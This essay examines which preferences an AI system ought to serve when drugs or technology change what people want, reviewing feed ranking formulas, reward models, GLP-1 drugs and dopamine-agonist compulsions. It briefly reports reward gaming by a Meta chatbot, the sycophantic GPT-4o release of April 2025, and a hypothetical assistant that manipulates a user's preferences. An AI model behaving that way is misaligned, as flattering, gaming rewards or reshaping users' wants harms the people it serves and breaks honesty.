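# Which preferences an AI should serve when technology can change what people want

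## Preferences, and what happens when they change

Engineers build many AI systems to give people what they prefer. A social media feed first shows the posts that a user seems likely to respond to, and developers train chatbots to give the kinds of answer that people have rated well. But preferences change, and technology can change them. GLP-1 drugs such as semaglutide weaken appetite. Dopamine agonists, which doctors prescribe for Parkinson's disease and restless legs syndrome, can cause a compulsion to gamble or shop. An AI system that someone talks to every day might also alter that person's tastes. When preferences have changed, somebody has to decide whether the system should serve the old ones or the new ones. This question belongs to AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people want them to, and to a much older philosophical debate about what it means for a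 life to go well.

### Preference, wanting, liking

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, in which a person ranks one thing over another. For example, a commuter may prefer taking the train to driving. Her actions or her words can be evidence of this preference. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences by choices alone, without reference to mental states, but most economists did not go that far. One problem with his definition is that the commuter may drive every day only because no train runs early enough. Li (2026) makes the same point about AI training data in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*: circumstances can keep people from acting on what they value, and the data seldom show when this has happened.

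Wanting and liking are narrower notions. Wanting is the pull towards something, and liking is the pleasure it gives. They usually occur together, but most people have kept eating crisps well after they stopped enjoying them. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) reviews the evidence that the brain produces the two separately, with the chemical messenger dopamine driving wanting but not liking. Rats that had lost 98 to 99 per cent of the dopamine in the relevant brain regions never ate on their own, but they still showed the normal facial signs of pleasure when given a sweet solution in the mouth. Parkinson's patients, whose dopamine is depleted, gave milkshakes normal ratings even when they were apathetic about such treats.

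In one experiment that Robinson and Berridge describe, cocaine users could press one button for saline or another for a dose of cocaine too weak to feel. They said that both buttons were worthless, but they kept pressing the cocaine button more. Someone who looked only at the presses would infer a preference that the users would have denied having.

A second-order preference is a preference about which preferences to have or act on. Someone who reaches for the phone all evening and wishes the urge would go away has one. In *Recommended Selves*, the philosopher Brown (2026) takes the idea from Harry Frankfurt and describes a lawyer who chose her career to please her parents. She wants to be a lawyer enough to turn up every day, but she does not endorse that desire and would like to be moved by painting instead.

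### How a click becomes a reward function

No training method has direct access to people's preferences. Engineers instead turn behaviour they can count into a reward function, a numerical score that the system is trained to maximise.

The feed on X, formerly Twitter, shows the simplest version. For each post that might appear, a neural network estimates the probability that the user will like it, repost it, reply to it and so on. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, set out how the code that X published in 2023 combined these estimates. It multiplied each probability p by a fixed weight w and added up the results:

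S = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

A reply had a weight of 13.5, a repost 1.0 and a like 0.5, and the posts with the highest S came first. A 2 per cent chance of a reply therefore added 0.27 to S, the same as a 54 per cent chance of a like. X has since cut the reply weight to 5.0 but still adds up the weighted probabilities, and *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) describes the same structure in the company's 2025 repository. Li and Gao point out that the probabilities are forecasts about the user, while the weights are the platform's own judgement of what each reaction is worth.

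Such formulas rarely count engagement alone. Brown reproduces a sample formula that subtracts points for probable clickbait and low-quality news. Brown objects that a platform can learn very little about second-order preferences from clicks. A user who wants to spend less time on the phone but fails produces much the same click record as a user who is happy spending that time.

Chatbots mostly learn from comparisons. Annotators see two replies to the same message and pick the better one, and engineers fit a reward model, a second neural network that gives every reply a score r. The usual recipe, which Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, used for Meta's AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, ties scores to choices like this:

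probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Two replies with equal scores have an even chance of being picked, and a lead of two points gives reply A a chance of about 88 per cent. Fitting the model means adjusting the scores until they predict the annotators' picks. Meta's annotators ranked replies by how engaging they were. Other models predicted whether a user would give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation within ten minutes, and the engineers used those predictions to choose which replies to train on.

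OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the last step, reinforcement learning. The language model writes responses to a prompt, the reward signals rate them, and an update makes the higher-rated responses more likely. Over many updates, the model's whole character shifts towards whatever the signals reward.

Training can reward something quite different from what people want. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward model trained at Meta to predict which replies would get a heart from the user, as about one message in a thousand did. Adding that prediction to the scores for helpfulness and safety produced up to 28 per cent more hearts in a live test. But when training gave hearts too much weight, the model began ending replies with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!" Users often gave hearts when signing off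 warmly, which is presumably why farewells scored well.

In April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o after adding users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's reward signals. The new version flattered users, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive actions, and OpenAI began to withdraw it within days. The company initially attributed the behavior to the combined effect of several changes, including the added ratings. The small group of users who tried the model before launch had liked it.

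### The assumption that wants stay put

Neither r nor S shows when a person gave a judgement, or whether the same person would give it again next year. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) observe in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* that existing alignment techniques model human preferences with a single reward function that never changes. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) finds this assumption in two places. Developers adopt a set of values or desired behaviours as a fixed target, and personalised assistants use the preferences they currently infer about a user as their fixed target.

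Companies do retrain on fresh data, which keeps the score current. But in doing so they assume, without argument, that the latest preferences are the ones to serve.

People's preferences change a good deal even without AI. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) collects the evidence from psychology and economics. Adolescents give more weight to novelty and peer approval, while older adults give more to close relationships. Hunger changes how patient people are. When two rewards are both far off, people plan to wait for the later one, then switch to the earlier one as it gets close. Choosing something also often makes people value it more.

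Some of these are not changes of preference in any deep sense, and it is hard to say which. Someone who has just eaten breakfast does not want another, but few would call that a change in what the person cares about. Carroll and colleagues, whose formal model allows a person's reward function to change and an AI to influence it, concede that present methods cannot distinguish the two. A reward function learned from behaviour mixes lasting preferences with moods, mistaken beliefs and plain errors. For example, a weak chess player's moves, taken at face value, suggest that the player wants to lose.

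### Alice and the fast food

Carroll and colleagues begin with a woman called Alice. She has health problems, so she asks her AI assistant to help her live more healthily and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to disregard that and help her order fast food.

The assistant cannot obey both instructions, and the conflict is more awkward than an ordinary change of mind because Alice gave the first instruction precisely to defeat the second. A fixed reward function does yield an answer, but the answer depends on when engineers happened to fit the function to Alice. Refusing would score well if they had fitted it on the day of her first request, and ordering would score well if they had fitted it on the evening of her second.

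It is also unclear what has changed. Alice may have thought again about her health and decided that she had been too strict. Or she may simply be hungry and want the burger, even though she does not expect to like it much and would prefer not to want it. She could say the same thing to the assistant in either case.

Carroll and colleagues then change the story. Suppose training had rewarded the assistant for Alice's future satisfaction, and soothing her worries about health raised her satisfaction more than endlessly encouraging her to eat well. The assistant soothes her, and Alice ends up routinely eating badly, without guilt and truly satisfied. When she made her first request, she would have been horrified by this outcome.

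### Induced, endorsed and regretted changes

In the second story, the cause of the change in Alice's preferences is separate from her attitude to the change. Saying only that the assistant manipulated her conflates the two.

A change of preference is "induced" if an outside intervention, such as a drug, a device or an AI system, caused it. The term is neutral, and a good teacher's enthusiasm for poetry can induce a change too. Calling a change induced implies a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. Carroll and colleagues measure an AI's influence against an inaction baseline, which is how the person's preferences would have developed had the AI done nothing. If Alice would have drifted back to burgers at the same pace anyway, the assistant's soothing did not induce the change.

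"Endorsed" and "regretted" describe a person's attitude toward a change in their preferences. A person endorses a change by approving of it, and regrets it by later wishing it had not happened. Either attitude is possible whatever caused the change. People regret changes that nobody induced, such as slowly losing a taste for playing the piano, and some are glad of changes that others engineered.

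Whether a person approves of a change can also depend on when they are asked. They may approve in advance but not afterwards, once they have the new preferences, or the reverse. In each of the invented cases below, an app caused the change, so the cases differ only in the person's attitude.

| | Approves afterwards | Does not approve afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| **Approved beforehand** | Omar asks a fitness app to turn him into someone who enjoys running. By spring he looks forward to his morning run, and he is glad he asked. | Priya asks a news app to make her care more about politics. A year later she cannot leave the headlines alone, and she wishes she had never asked. |
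| **Did not approve beforehand** | Tom despises opera and would have refused any attempt to convert him. A music app slips arias into his playlists, and he now holds a season ticket and feels grateful. | Lena has no interest in gambling. Prompts in a mobile game draw her into betting every night, and she hates the urge. |

The bottom row includes both people who would have said no, like Tom, and people who never considered the matter, like Lena. The right-hand column is similarly broad, because a person can withhold approval without regretting what happened, though Priya and Lena both regret it. Alice, in the story where the assistant soothes her, belongs in the same cell as Tom.

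The table leaves out a third standpoint, which is whether the person approves during the change. Omar may curse the app on a dark February morning, though he approved in January and will approve again in May. Lena may be delighted with hers on a night when she is winning. Hearts, thumbs and clicks nearly all come from this standpoint, because people give them while using the system.

### Whose preferences could count

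The main answers to the question, applied to Alice, are these:

- **The preferences she has now.** The assistant should go by what Alice wants at the time of acting, and order the food.
- **The preferences from before the change.** The assistant should hold to what Alice asked for at the start, and refuse.
- **The preferences from after the change.** The assistant should go by how Alice will judge matters once her preferences have changed.
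- **The preferences she endorses on reflection.** The assistant should serve whichever desire Alice would stand behind after thinking it through.
- **The preferences that formed properly.** The assistant should give weight to a preference according to how Alice came by it, discounting one that arose through deception, for instance.
- **None of them as the final standard.** The assistant should follow standards suited to its role, much as a doctor or a teacher does, and treat Alice's preferences as one consideration among others.

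## Drugs that weaken appetite and craving

Many people now take GLP-1 drugs, which change how much they want to eat, and most of them asked for the drugs. Unlike the invented case of Alice, this is a real example of an induced change in desire that people approved of beforehand.

Someone on semaglutide who leaves half a plate of chips may want the chips less, enjoy them less or just be full, and an onlooker could not tell which. The difference matters to anyone trying to serve that person's preferences, because if she is only full, she likes chips as much as ever and may well want them tomorrow.

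### Two routes to eating less

Cells in the small intestine release a hormone called GLP-1, and some brain areas involved in reward also make it. Semaglutide mimics this hormone. The drug slows the emptying of the stomach, as Ryan and Savulescu (2025) explain in *The Ethics of Ozempic and Wegovy*, and acts on parts of the brain that signal hunger and fullness. A person on the drug feels full after a smaller meal and stays full longer.

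The second route runs through the brain's reward circuits. Choi, Nho and colleagues (2025), in *Brain activity associated with breakthrough food preoccupation in an individual on tirzepatide*, note that the nucleus accumbens, a small region deep in the brain, has receptors for GLP-1 and for GIP, the other gut hormone that tirzepatide mimics. This region belongs to the dopamine circuit that drives wanting. Animal studies cited by Klausen, Justesen and colleagues (2026) in *Once-weekly semaglutide versus placebo in patients with alcohol use disorder* suggest that GLP-1 drugs reduce drinking only if they stimulate receptors in the brain. Nobody has yet worked out the molecular steps.

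The two routes are hard to separate in practice. Food appeals more to a hungry person, so a drug that only made people feel fuller would also make them want food less. Choi and colleagues add that many researchers now think the old division between eating for energy and eating for pleasure is too simple.

### Food noise

Patients often say these drugs quiet "food noise". Fernandes, Guimarães and colleagues (2026), in *Food Noise*, quote one definition of it as persistent thoughts about food that a person finds unwanted or unpleasant and that may do harm. Researchers have not agreed on a single definition. The review *Food Noise in Obesity* distinguishes it from satiation, which ends a meal, and satiety, which delays the next one. It also distinguishes it from craving, an intense urge for a particular food, although food noise and craving overlap.

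Food noise means unwanted thoughts about food, so if two people think about lunch equally often, only the one who wishes the thoughts would stop has it. Because the definition includes this second-order preference, a drug that quiets food noise removes something the person already wanted gone. This isn't true of appetite in general, which most people are happy to have.

Patients first used the term, which then spread through social media. *And just like that, quiet*, a study of TikTok videos, reports that online searches for the term first rose in early 2023 and that sellers of obesity treatments now promise to "silence" the noise. Some people may have learned from an advertisement that their thoughts about food were a symptom.

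### Six weeks on tirzepatide

The most detailed evidence on what these drugs change comes from Martin, Carmichael and colleagues (2025), in *Tirzepatide on ingestive behavior in adults with overweight or obesity*. Several of the researchers work for Eli Lilly, which makes tirzepatide. The team randomly assigned 114 adults without diabetes to weekly tirzepatide, a weekly placebo or daily liraglutide, an older GLP-1 drug. At the start and after three and six weeks, participants filled in questionnaires about appetite, looked at photographs of food in a brain scanner, and ate as much as they liked at a lunch.

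| What the researchers measured | What it bears on | Tirzepatide compared with placebo at week 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Calories eaten at lunch | Behaviour | About 530 fewer |
| Hunger and fullness before eating | Fullness | Less hunger, more fullness |
| Hunger and fullness after eating | Fullness | No difference |
| Cravings for fatty, sweet, starchy and fast foods | Wanting | Lower |
| Cravings for fruit and vegetables | Wanting | No difference |
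| Tendency to overeat when food is in sight or under stress | Wanting | Lower |
| Deliberate restraint in eating | Effort | No reliable difference |
| Pleasure in the taste of food | Liking | Not tested |

Before treatment, the tirzepatide group ate about 930 calories at lunch. By week 3, a typical member ate less than half that much but felt as full afterwards as people on placebo did. This is good evidence of a change in fullness.

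The craving scores also suggest a change in wanting. Participants rated their cravings on an empty stomach, but those on tirzepatide already felt fuller than the others, so fullness may explain part of the drop. It does not easily explain why cravings for fruit and vegetables held steady, since fullness should reduce those too. But few people crave vegetables strongly, and those scores may have started too low to fall much. At the lunch, people on tirzepatide ate less fat, carbohydrate and protein.

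The scans were inconclusive. Martin and colleagues found no difference between the groups in the brain's response to highly palatable foods as a whole. At week 3, four brain regions responded less to pictures of cakes, cookies and other foods high in both fat and sugar on tirzepatide than on placebo, but the difference was gone by week 6. The researchers made many such comparisons without correcting for the number, so a few differences could have appeared by chance. They also had no usable signal from the ventral striatum, which contains the nucleus accumbens.

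There is less evidence on liking. Martin and colleagues cite an earlier study in which 12 weeks of semaglutide lowered people's stated liking for fatty savoury foods, but not for fatty sweet ones. In *Changes in Eating Behavior and Food Preferences After Semaglutide or Tirzepatide Initiation*, Camajani, Frigerio and colleagues (2026) asked 38 patients whether food gave them less pleasure after three months. The average answer was 3.7 on a ten-point scale, a moderate loss. Ten of the 38 said they had come to prefer savoury food to sweet. But the study had no control group, and more than half of the patients reported at least moderate nausea or changes in taste. Nausea usually makes food less enjoyable, so the pleasure might return once the nausea passed.

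### Recordings from one patient

Choi and colleagues recorded electrical activity directly from the nucleus accumbens in three women with severe obesity who often lost control of their eating. Surgeons had implanted electrodes there as part of a trial of brain stimulation. When a craving came on, each woman swiped a magnet over a device under her scalp, and the device saved a recording of 90 or 180 seconds. In the first two women, slow electrical activity was stronger during severe preoccupation with food than at rest. After some months of stimulation, that difference disappeared and the women reported fewer episodes.

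The third woman, who was 60, received no stimulation during the period that Choi and colleagues describe, but she was taking tirzepatide for diabetes. Before the operation, she had reported 19 episodes of uncontrolled eating in a month. Thoughts of food led her to order meals or snack continually, even though she wanted to resist. In the second to fourth months after surgery, on a high dose of the drug, she reported five episodes of severe preoccupation with food, and the recordings from those episodes looked like the recordings at rest. In the next three months she reported 11, and the slow activity had returned, although she was by then on the maximum dose.

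She made the recordings when she felt a craving, so they concern wanting and do not show whether she enjoyed the food. They also come from one person, with four usable recordings of severe preoccupation from the quiet months and six from the later ones. Her doctors could not stop the drug for comparison, so recovery from surgery or the passage of time might explain the pattern.

Evidence from larger studies on whether the effect fades is mixed. Camajani and colleagues describe a study in which semaglutide suppressed appetite more than placebo at 20 weeks but no longer reliably did so at 40 or 60. In STEP 5, a two-year trial of semaglutide, participants' improved control over cravings and reduced cravings for savoury food both lasted. If what a person wants in the third month differs from what she wants in the sixth at much the same dose, it may be a mistake to treat her preferences "on the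 drug" as a single set.

### Trials in people who drink heavily

Trials in heavy drinkers partly test whether these drugs weaken wanting itself, because people rarely drink heavily out of hunger. Klausen and colleagues recruited 108 adults in Copenhagen who had obesity and alcohol use disorder, a condition in which people lose control of their drinking. All had sought help. For 26 weeks they received weekly injections of semaglutide or placebo, along with up to ten sessions of cognitive behavioural therapy. During the injections they wore blindfolds and listened to music through headphones, so that the click of the semaglutide pen would not reveal which treatment they were getting.

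At the start, participants drank heavily on about 17 days out of 30, with heavy drinking defined as at least 60 grams of alcohol in a day for a man or 48 for a woman. The share of heavy drinking days fell by 41.1 percentage points on semaglutide and by 26.4 on placebo. After adjusting for each person's starting level, the estimated difference was 13.7 points, or roughly four days a month. A blood marker of alcohol use fell on semaglutide and stayed flat on placebo, which supports the participants' reports of their drinking.

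Scores on the Penn Alcohol Craving Scale, a questionnaire about everyday craving, also fell more on semaglutide than on placebo, by 9.2 points compared with 6.1. This suggests that people wanted alcohol less, though nausea could also explain the difference. Nausea affected 57 per cent of the semaglutide group and 7 per cent of the placebo group, and 24 per cent of the semaglutide group developed an aversion to food, compared with 2 per cent on placebo. Klausen and colleagues reply that the nausea mostly passed while drinking stayed down. But they did not measure nausea systematically, so they could not check whether the people who felt sickest cut back most. Some participants had probably also guessed which treatment they were getting. Five people left the placebo group after getting semaglutide elsewhere.

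*Oral Semaglutide Shows Promise for Reducing Alcohol Consumption* (Psychiatric News, 2026) describes a smaller trial at the University of Colorado that had mixed results. Joseph Schacht and colleagues gave 50 adults with alcohol use disorder a daily semaglutide pill or a placebo for eight weeks. In week 6, participants held and smelled their favourite drink for three minutes and then rated their craving. The two groups' ratings did not differ significantly, so the trial missed its main goal. But the semaglutide group had fewer heavy drinking days, and their everyday craving fell on the same Penn scale.

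The researchers wonder whether a single question was too crude to detect a change in craving. It is also possible that semaglutide makes people think about alcohol less often during the week but does little to reduce craving once they are holding a drink. Participants' expectations could also have affected the results. AJMC's *Can Oral Semaglutide Reduce Heavy Drinking in Alcohol Use Disorder?* (2026) reports that people on placebo guessed their treatment correctly more often than people on the drug, and that the trial had no blood marker to check participants' reports of their drinking.

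An earlier trial of exenatide, another GLP-1 drug, had almost the reverse result. In 127 patients, according to the review *GLP‐1 Receptor Agonists for Treating Alcohol Use Disorder*, exenatide weakened the response of reward-related brain areas to pictures or other reminders of alcohol, but it did not reduce heavy drinking days more than placebo did. Craving in front of a drink, brain activity and actual drinking evidently don't always change together, so a researcher who measured only one of them could easily mistake the drug's effect.

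Unlike most of these patients, the 48 people studied in *Once-Weekly Semaglutide in Adults With Alcohol Use Disorder* (Hendershot, Bremmer and colleagues, 2025) had not asked for help with their drinking. Those given a low dose of the drug still craved alcohol less than those given a placebo, and drank less when offered it in the laboratory. Hendershot and colleagues also mention a growing number of anecdotes about people who started a GLP-1 drug for other reasons and then drank less. The drug can weaken a desire whether or not the person already wanted to lose it. A man who takes it for diabetes may lose his taste for wine, and he might welcome or regret that depending on how he felt about wine.

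### What patients say about control

*Patient Experiences With GLP-1 Receptor Agonists* (De Vere Hunt, Ramirez-Posada and colleagues, 2026) is based on interviews with 30 American adults about life on the drugs. *Quieting the Food Noise* (Handler, 2026), an article for Stanford's Department of Medicine, quotes some of them. One participant used to feel an "almost frenzied" need to eat any food in sight before leaving the kitchen. Another said of life on the drug, "The eating isn't telling me what to do."

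These people describe finally being able to act as they wanted to, and do not sound as though someone had overridden their preferences. In terms of wanting and liking, they report less wanting, and several link their earlier cravings to boredom or sadness and hardly mention enjoyment. Some put up with vomiting and severe stomach pain to keep the benefit, while others found the side effects intolerable and stopped.

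De Vere Hunt and colleagues recruited their 30 volunteers through a research registry and by word of mouth, so the group may not be typical. When interviewed, 23 were still taking a GLP-1 drug, and people who disliked the change are more likely to have already stopped. The drug may also have shaped the approval of those still taking it.

### After the last dose

Many people who start a GLP-1 drug later stop taking it, and De Vere Hunt and colleagues note that their weight then returns rapidly. Standen, Phelan and Tomiyama also observe that people who stop tend to regain weight (*An experimental investigation of the stigmatization of weight loss and regain*, 2026). Weight is only an indirect measure of whether the old appetite has come back, because a body that has lost weight also burns less energy. A person could regain some weight without wanting food as much as before. The Copenhagen alcohol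 trial lacks even indirect evidence of whether craving returns, because Klausen and colleagues collected no data on drinking after week 26. They telephoned participants five weeks after the trial ended, but only to check on their safety.

If appetite does return, the change lasts only as long as the treatment. That makes it easier to undo than gastric surgery, which Ryan and Savulescu consider an advantage of the drug. But it also means a person's preferences can depend on whether she can pay. One of the people in Handler's article lost 70 pounds between January and April, then stopped because tuition was due. Others stop because of side effects or shortages, so quitting is poor evidence that someone disliked having less appetite or wanted their old appetite back.

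### Whether something is lost with the desire

Ryan and Savulescu argue for using drugs to remove desires. They compare semaglutide with Antabuse, which makes people sick if they drink, and with gastric surgery, which can make them sick if they overeat. Those two treatments change behavior but may leave the desire in place, still occupying the person's attention. They argue that semaglutide "frees a person from the problematic desire". Their argument relies on a view of autonomy in which people are free when they have the desires they want to have. On that view, someone who takes the drug to stop craving food is in effect choosing her own desires, and becomes freer.

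The argument fits the interviews well but the trials less well. Quite a few people on semaglutide feel sick or develop an aversion to food, which makes the drug more like Antabuse than Ryan and Savulescu allow. But nausea can't fully explain the results, since Martin and colleagues found much the same on tirzepatide when they left out everyone who had felt sick or vomited. "Choosing" is also too strong a word. A patient can choose to take the drug, but she can't choose to lose her desire for midnight snacks and keep her desire for Sunday lunch with her family. Drugs in general don't give people the desires they would choose either. Dopamine agonists, for example, can cause compulsions.

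In *Beyond the prescription*, a group of social scientists object that the drugs recast hunger, a normal bodily response, as a problem to solve. They add that food plays a large part in people's social lives and in their sense of who they are. They quote a Danish person on Saxenda, a brand of liraglutide, who would plan to have a piece of chocolate, look at it and almost throw up. This person called the drug effective, but judging by the quotation alone, it had replaced a pleasure with disgust.

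The critics accept that some people struggle with thoughts of food. Their deeper objection is that people would not treat eating as something to manage with a drug if society did not despise fat bodies. If they are right, a patient who wants to want less food may be expressing a prejudice she has absorbed. Ryan and Savulescu treat her second-order preference as authoritative, so they cannot answer this objection unless they can also say which second-order preferences are really hers.

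Still, the complaint is weaker than it might seem, because a person can pick up a wish from an unkind culture and also have sound reasons for it. The woman in Choi's study was distressed by eating she was trying to stop, and telling her that hunger is normal would not have helped her much. The complaint is strongest for people whose appetite was ordinary and whose main trouble was other people's opinion of their weight.

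Giles Yeo, a University of Cambridge geneticist whom Ryan and Savulescu quote, fears that governments will use the drugs to avoid hard decisions about food policy. Changing what people want is often easier than changing their surroundings. Yeo also points out that people can eat less and still eat badly. Ryan and Savulescu agree that governments should promote better nutrition, but they do not think this is a reason to withhold the drug from patients.

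Another objection is that losing weight is admirable because it is hard, so a drug that removes the temptation also removes the achievement. One commentator whom Ryan and Savulescu discuss called Ozempic "cheating", and a participant in the Stanford interviews had encountered the view that it is "a cop-out". Ryan and Savulescu answer that patients still need plenty of effort to keep up the treatment, put up with side effects and, for the best results, diet and exercise. They compare these patients with athletes who take stimulants and still have to train. The comparison may not help their case, since many people think doping makes a win less admirable.

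The people in Handler's article support the claim about effort when they describe having to shop, plan and cook differently. But in the tirzepatide trial, people ate far less without any reliable rise in deliberate restraint, so the drug does seem to reduce how much they have to resist food. A critic could say that resisting was the part of the effort that deserved credit.

A better reply is that nobody demands this struggle of anyone else. Some people are born with a mild appetite and stay slim without trying, and no one accuses them of cheating. Participants in a study by De Vere Hunt and colleagues felt that people accepted the drugs as treatment for diabetes but looked down on the same drugs as treatment for obesity. A patient with diabetes who takes semaglutide avoids just as much effort, so the disapproval probably comes more from blaming people for their weight than from valuing self-control.

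## Drugs that create compulsions

Most people who take a GLP-1 drug hope to want something less. People take dopamine agonists to relieve the slow, stiff and shaky movement of Parkinson's disease or the irresistible urge to move that comes with restless legs syndrome, and some of them develop a craving they never had before.

Claire, one of the people this happened to, told her story in the BBC's *Doctors didn't warn women of 'risky sex' drug urges*. She took the agonist ropinirole for restless legs, and it worked very well for about a year. Then she began going out in the early hours to look for sex with strangers, in increasingly dangerous places, although she had a partner. It took her years to connect the urges with the drug, and they disappeared almost immediately when she stopped taking it.

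### How the drugs act on wanting

Parkinson's disease destroys dopamine-producing cells unevenly. Scanferla and Djamshidian (2026), in *Neuropsychological aspects of impulse control disorders in Parkinson's disease*, explain that the worst early losses are in the cells that supply the dorsal striatum, which controls movement. The ventral striatum, part of the reward circuit that drives wanting, keeps more of its supply. A drug dose large enough to restore movement may therefore overstimulate that circuit. Researchers call this the "dopamine overdose" hypothesis.

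A dopamine agonist imitates dopamine by activating its receptors, and improves movement mainly through the D2 type. *The role of metacognitive beliefs in impulse control disorders and addictive-like behaviors* explains that the most common agonists also bind strongly to D3 receptors, which are relatively plentiful in the ventral striatum. Pramipexole favours D3 over D2 about eightfold, according to the review *Neuronal Dopamine D3 Receptors*. In *Dopamine Agonists and Pathologic Behaviors*, Kelley, Duker and Chiu (2012) argue that this preference explains the compulsions, because D3 receptors help shape how people experience novelty, reward and risk.

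If dopamine drives wanting but not liking, overstimulating the dopamine system should make a betting shop more tempting without making a win more enjoyable. Brain scans fit the prediction about temptation. Scanferla and Djamshidian report that when patients with impulse control disorders see reminders of a reward, they release more dopamine in the ventral striatum than other patients do.

The clearest behavioural example is punding, in which a patient spends hours sorting, collecting or dismantling objects. Patients often find it unrewarding but become anxious or annoyed when interrupted. Compulsive gambling and sex are less clear examples. By the usual medical definition, tension builds before a compulsive act and pleasure or relief follows it, so these patients may well enjoy some of what they do.

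D3 binding does not fully explain the compulsions. *Impulse control and correlation to dopamine agonist serum concentrations* points out that another agonist, cabergoline, is linked to compulsions even though it does not bind to D3 receptors. Uneven cell loss cannot be the whole explanation either, since people with restless legs but not Parkinson's disease also develop compulsions. The way the drug enters the body may matter too. Estimated risk is as high as 17.7 per cent for pramipexole and 15.5 per cent for ropinirole, but only 2 to 9 per cent for rotigotine, which patients absorb through the skin.

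### Compulsions in people with no history of them

A person with an impulse control disorder repeatedly fails to resist an urge to do something harmful, usually gambling, buying, binge eating or sexual behaviour. About half of patients with one such disorder also have another. Scanferla and Djamshidian also describe rarer forms, including giving away ruinous amounts of money. One man began maiming and killing cats after he started ropinirole, and stopped when he came off it.

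Sarah, another of the twenty women who spoke to the BBC, was in her fifties and had little interest in sex when she started taking an agonist. She began selling videos of sex acts online and arranging telephone sex with strangers, and her shopping left her £30,000 in debt. "I knew that the behaviour wasn't me, but I couldn't control it," she said. A third woman, Sue, ran up gambling debts of £80,000.

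These women describe desires that seemed to come from nowhere, but not all patients do. Baig, Kelly and colleagues (2019), in *Impulse control disorders in Parkinson disease and RBD*, interviewed patients from a large Oxford-run cohort. Nine had a full disorder, and only two of them recalled similar behaviour before they had Parkinson's. Among the 29 with milder symptoms, at least 13 said that the drug had exaggerated a long-standing habit, most often binge eating under stress. So an agonist sometimes seems to create a desire and sometimes to strengthen one, and for a person who has always enjoyed the occasional bet, it may be impossible to say which has happened.

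### How often it happens

Weintraub, Koester and Potenza (2010), in *Impulse control disorders in Parkinson disease*, studied 3,090 patients with Parkinson's disease, chosen at random from those attending clinics in the United States and Canada. The interviewers did not know which drugs each patient took. HealthDay's *Impulse Control Disorders Common in Parkinson's Disease* reports that 17.1 per cent of patients on a dopamine agonist had at least one impulse control disorder, compared with 6.9 per cent of the others. Boehringer Ingelheim, which makes the agonist pramipexole, paid for part of the study.

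*Longitudinal analysis of impulse control disorders in Parkinson's disease* (Corvol, Artaud and colleagues, 2018) found a much higher figure. The study followed 411 people, diagnosed with Parkinson's within the previous five years, for about three years on average. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Impulse-control disorders common in Parkinson's patients taking dopamine agonists* (2018) reports that the study's five-year cumulative incidence was 51.5 per cent among those who had ever taken an agonist, compared with 12.4 per cent among those who never had.

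The two results are compatible because the researchers counted different things. Weintraub and colleagues counted only people who had a disorder when interviewed, leaving out those who had already recovered and those who would develop one later. Corvol and colleagues estimated how many people would develop a disorder at any time within five years, whether or not it lasted. In the same way, far more people catch a cold over a winter than have one on any given day.

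The yearly rates make this clearer. The American Academy of Neurology's *Half of Those on Parkinson's Drugs May Develop Impulse Control Problems* (2018) reports 119 new cases per 1,000 person-years among people who had taken an agonist, a person-year being one person followed for one year. If that rate held steady, the share of people affected within five years would be

1 − e^(−0.119 × 5) ≈ 45 per cent

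This is close to the published figure, and it corresponds to a risk of only about one in nine in any single year. If recoveries balanced new cases and the average disorder lasted about 1.7 years, this yearly rate would leave about 17.1 per cent of patients with a disorder at any one time. This calculation is rough, because the two teams also identified disorders differently.

Corvol and colleagues relied on a single item in a standard rating scale for Parkinson's disease, according to The Hospitalist's *Neurologists may miss the boat on impulse control disorders*. *Contributing Factors and Evolution of Impulse Control Disorder* (Binck, Pauly and colleagues, 2020) is a useful comparison because it used the same item to assess 470 patients in Luxembourg at one point in time.

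| Study | How researchers identified a disorder | What they counted | With an agonist | Without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weintraub and colleagues | Interview | People with a disorder at the time | 17.1% | 6.9% |
| Binck and colleagues | One item on a rating scale | People with a disorder at the time | 15.4% | 6.9% |
| Corvol and colleagues | One item on a rating scale | People who developed a disorder within five years | 51.5% | 12.4% |

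Most of the difference therefore seems to come from the period the researchers counted over. But a brief question can also pick up behaviour that falls well short of a disorder. Baig and colleagues gave a screening questionnaire to people without Parkinson's, and 21 per cent screened positive, although interviews found a disorder in only 0.7 per cent. Of the 88 Parkinson's patients who screened positive and were then interviewed, nine met the full criteria. Some of the people counted in the 51.5 per cent figure probably had a troublesome habit rather than a ruinous compulsion.

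In all these studies, doctors decided who got an agonist. They tend to give the drugs to younger patients, who are also more prone to impulse control disorders, so age could account for part of the gap. About 87 per cent of participants in Corvol's study had taken an agonist at some point, which left a small comparison group. Corvol and colleagues estimate that disorders were 4.2 times as common among people who had taken an agonist, but the margin of error runs from 1.8 to 10.1. In a snapshot study, someone who gave up an agonist because of gambling, and still gambles, would count as a case among the people not taking the drug. Many patients also hide what they are doing, which pushes every estimate down.

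The case that the drugs cause the compulsions is still strong. In Corvol's data, disorders were more common at higher doses and after longer treatment, and levodopa, the other main Parkinson's drug, was not as strongly linked to them. The disorders also tended to go away when people stopped taking the agonist.

### Reducing or stopping the drug

Corvol and colleagues followed 30 people with an impulse control disorder who stopped taking their dopamine agonist, and half no longer had the disorder within a year. Some people recover much faster. In an account published by the charity MS-UK, a man who took ropinirole for restless legs says his desire to gamble had completely gone two weeks after he stopped taking the drug.

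A drug-induced desire that vanishes so quickly looks more like a symptom than a change of heart. But half of Corvol's group still had a problem a year later, and nobody knows whether the drug had left a lasting change in the brain or the behaviour had become a habit. Other circumstances also matter. Baig and colleagues interviewed 28 people twice, at least a year apart, and found no clear relation between changes in dose and changes in severity. One woman's overspending had eased as she recovered from a long period of low mood, and another participant credited joining community groups for their improvement.

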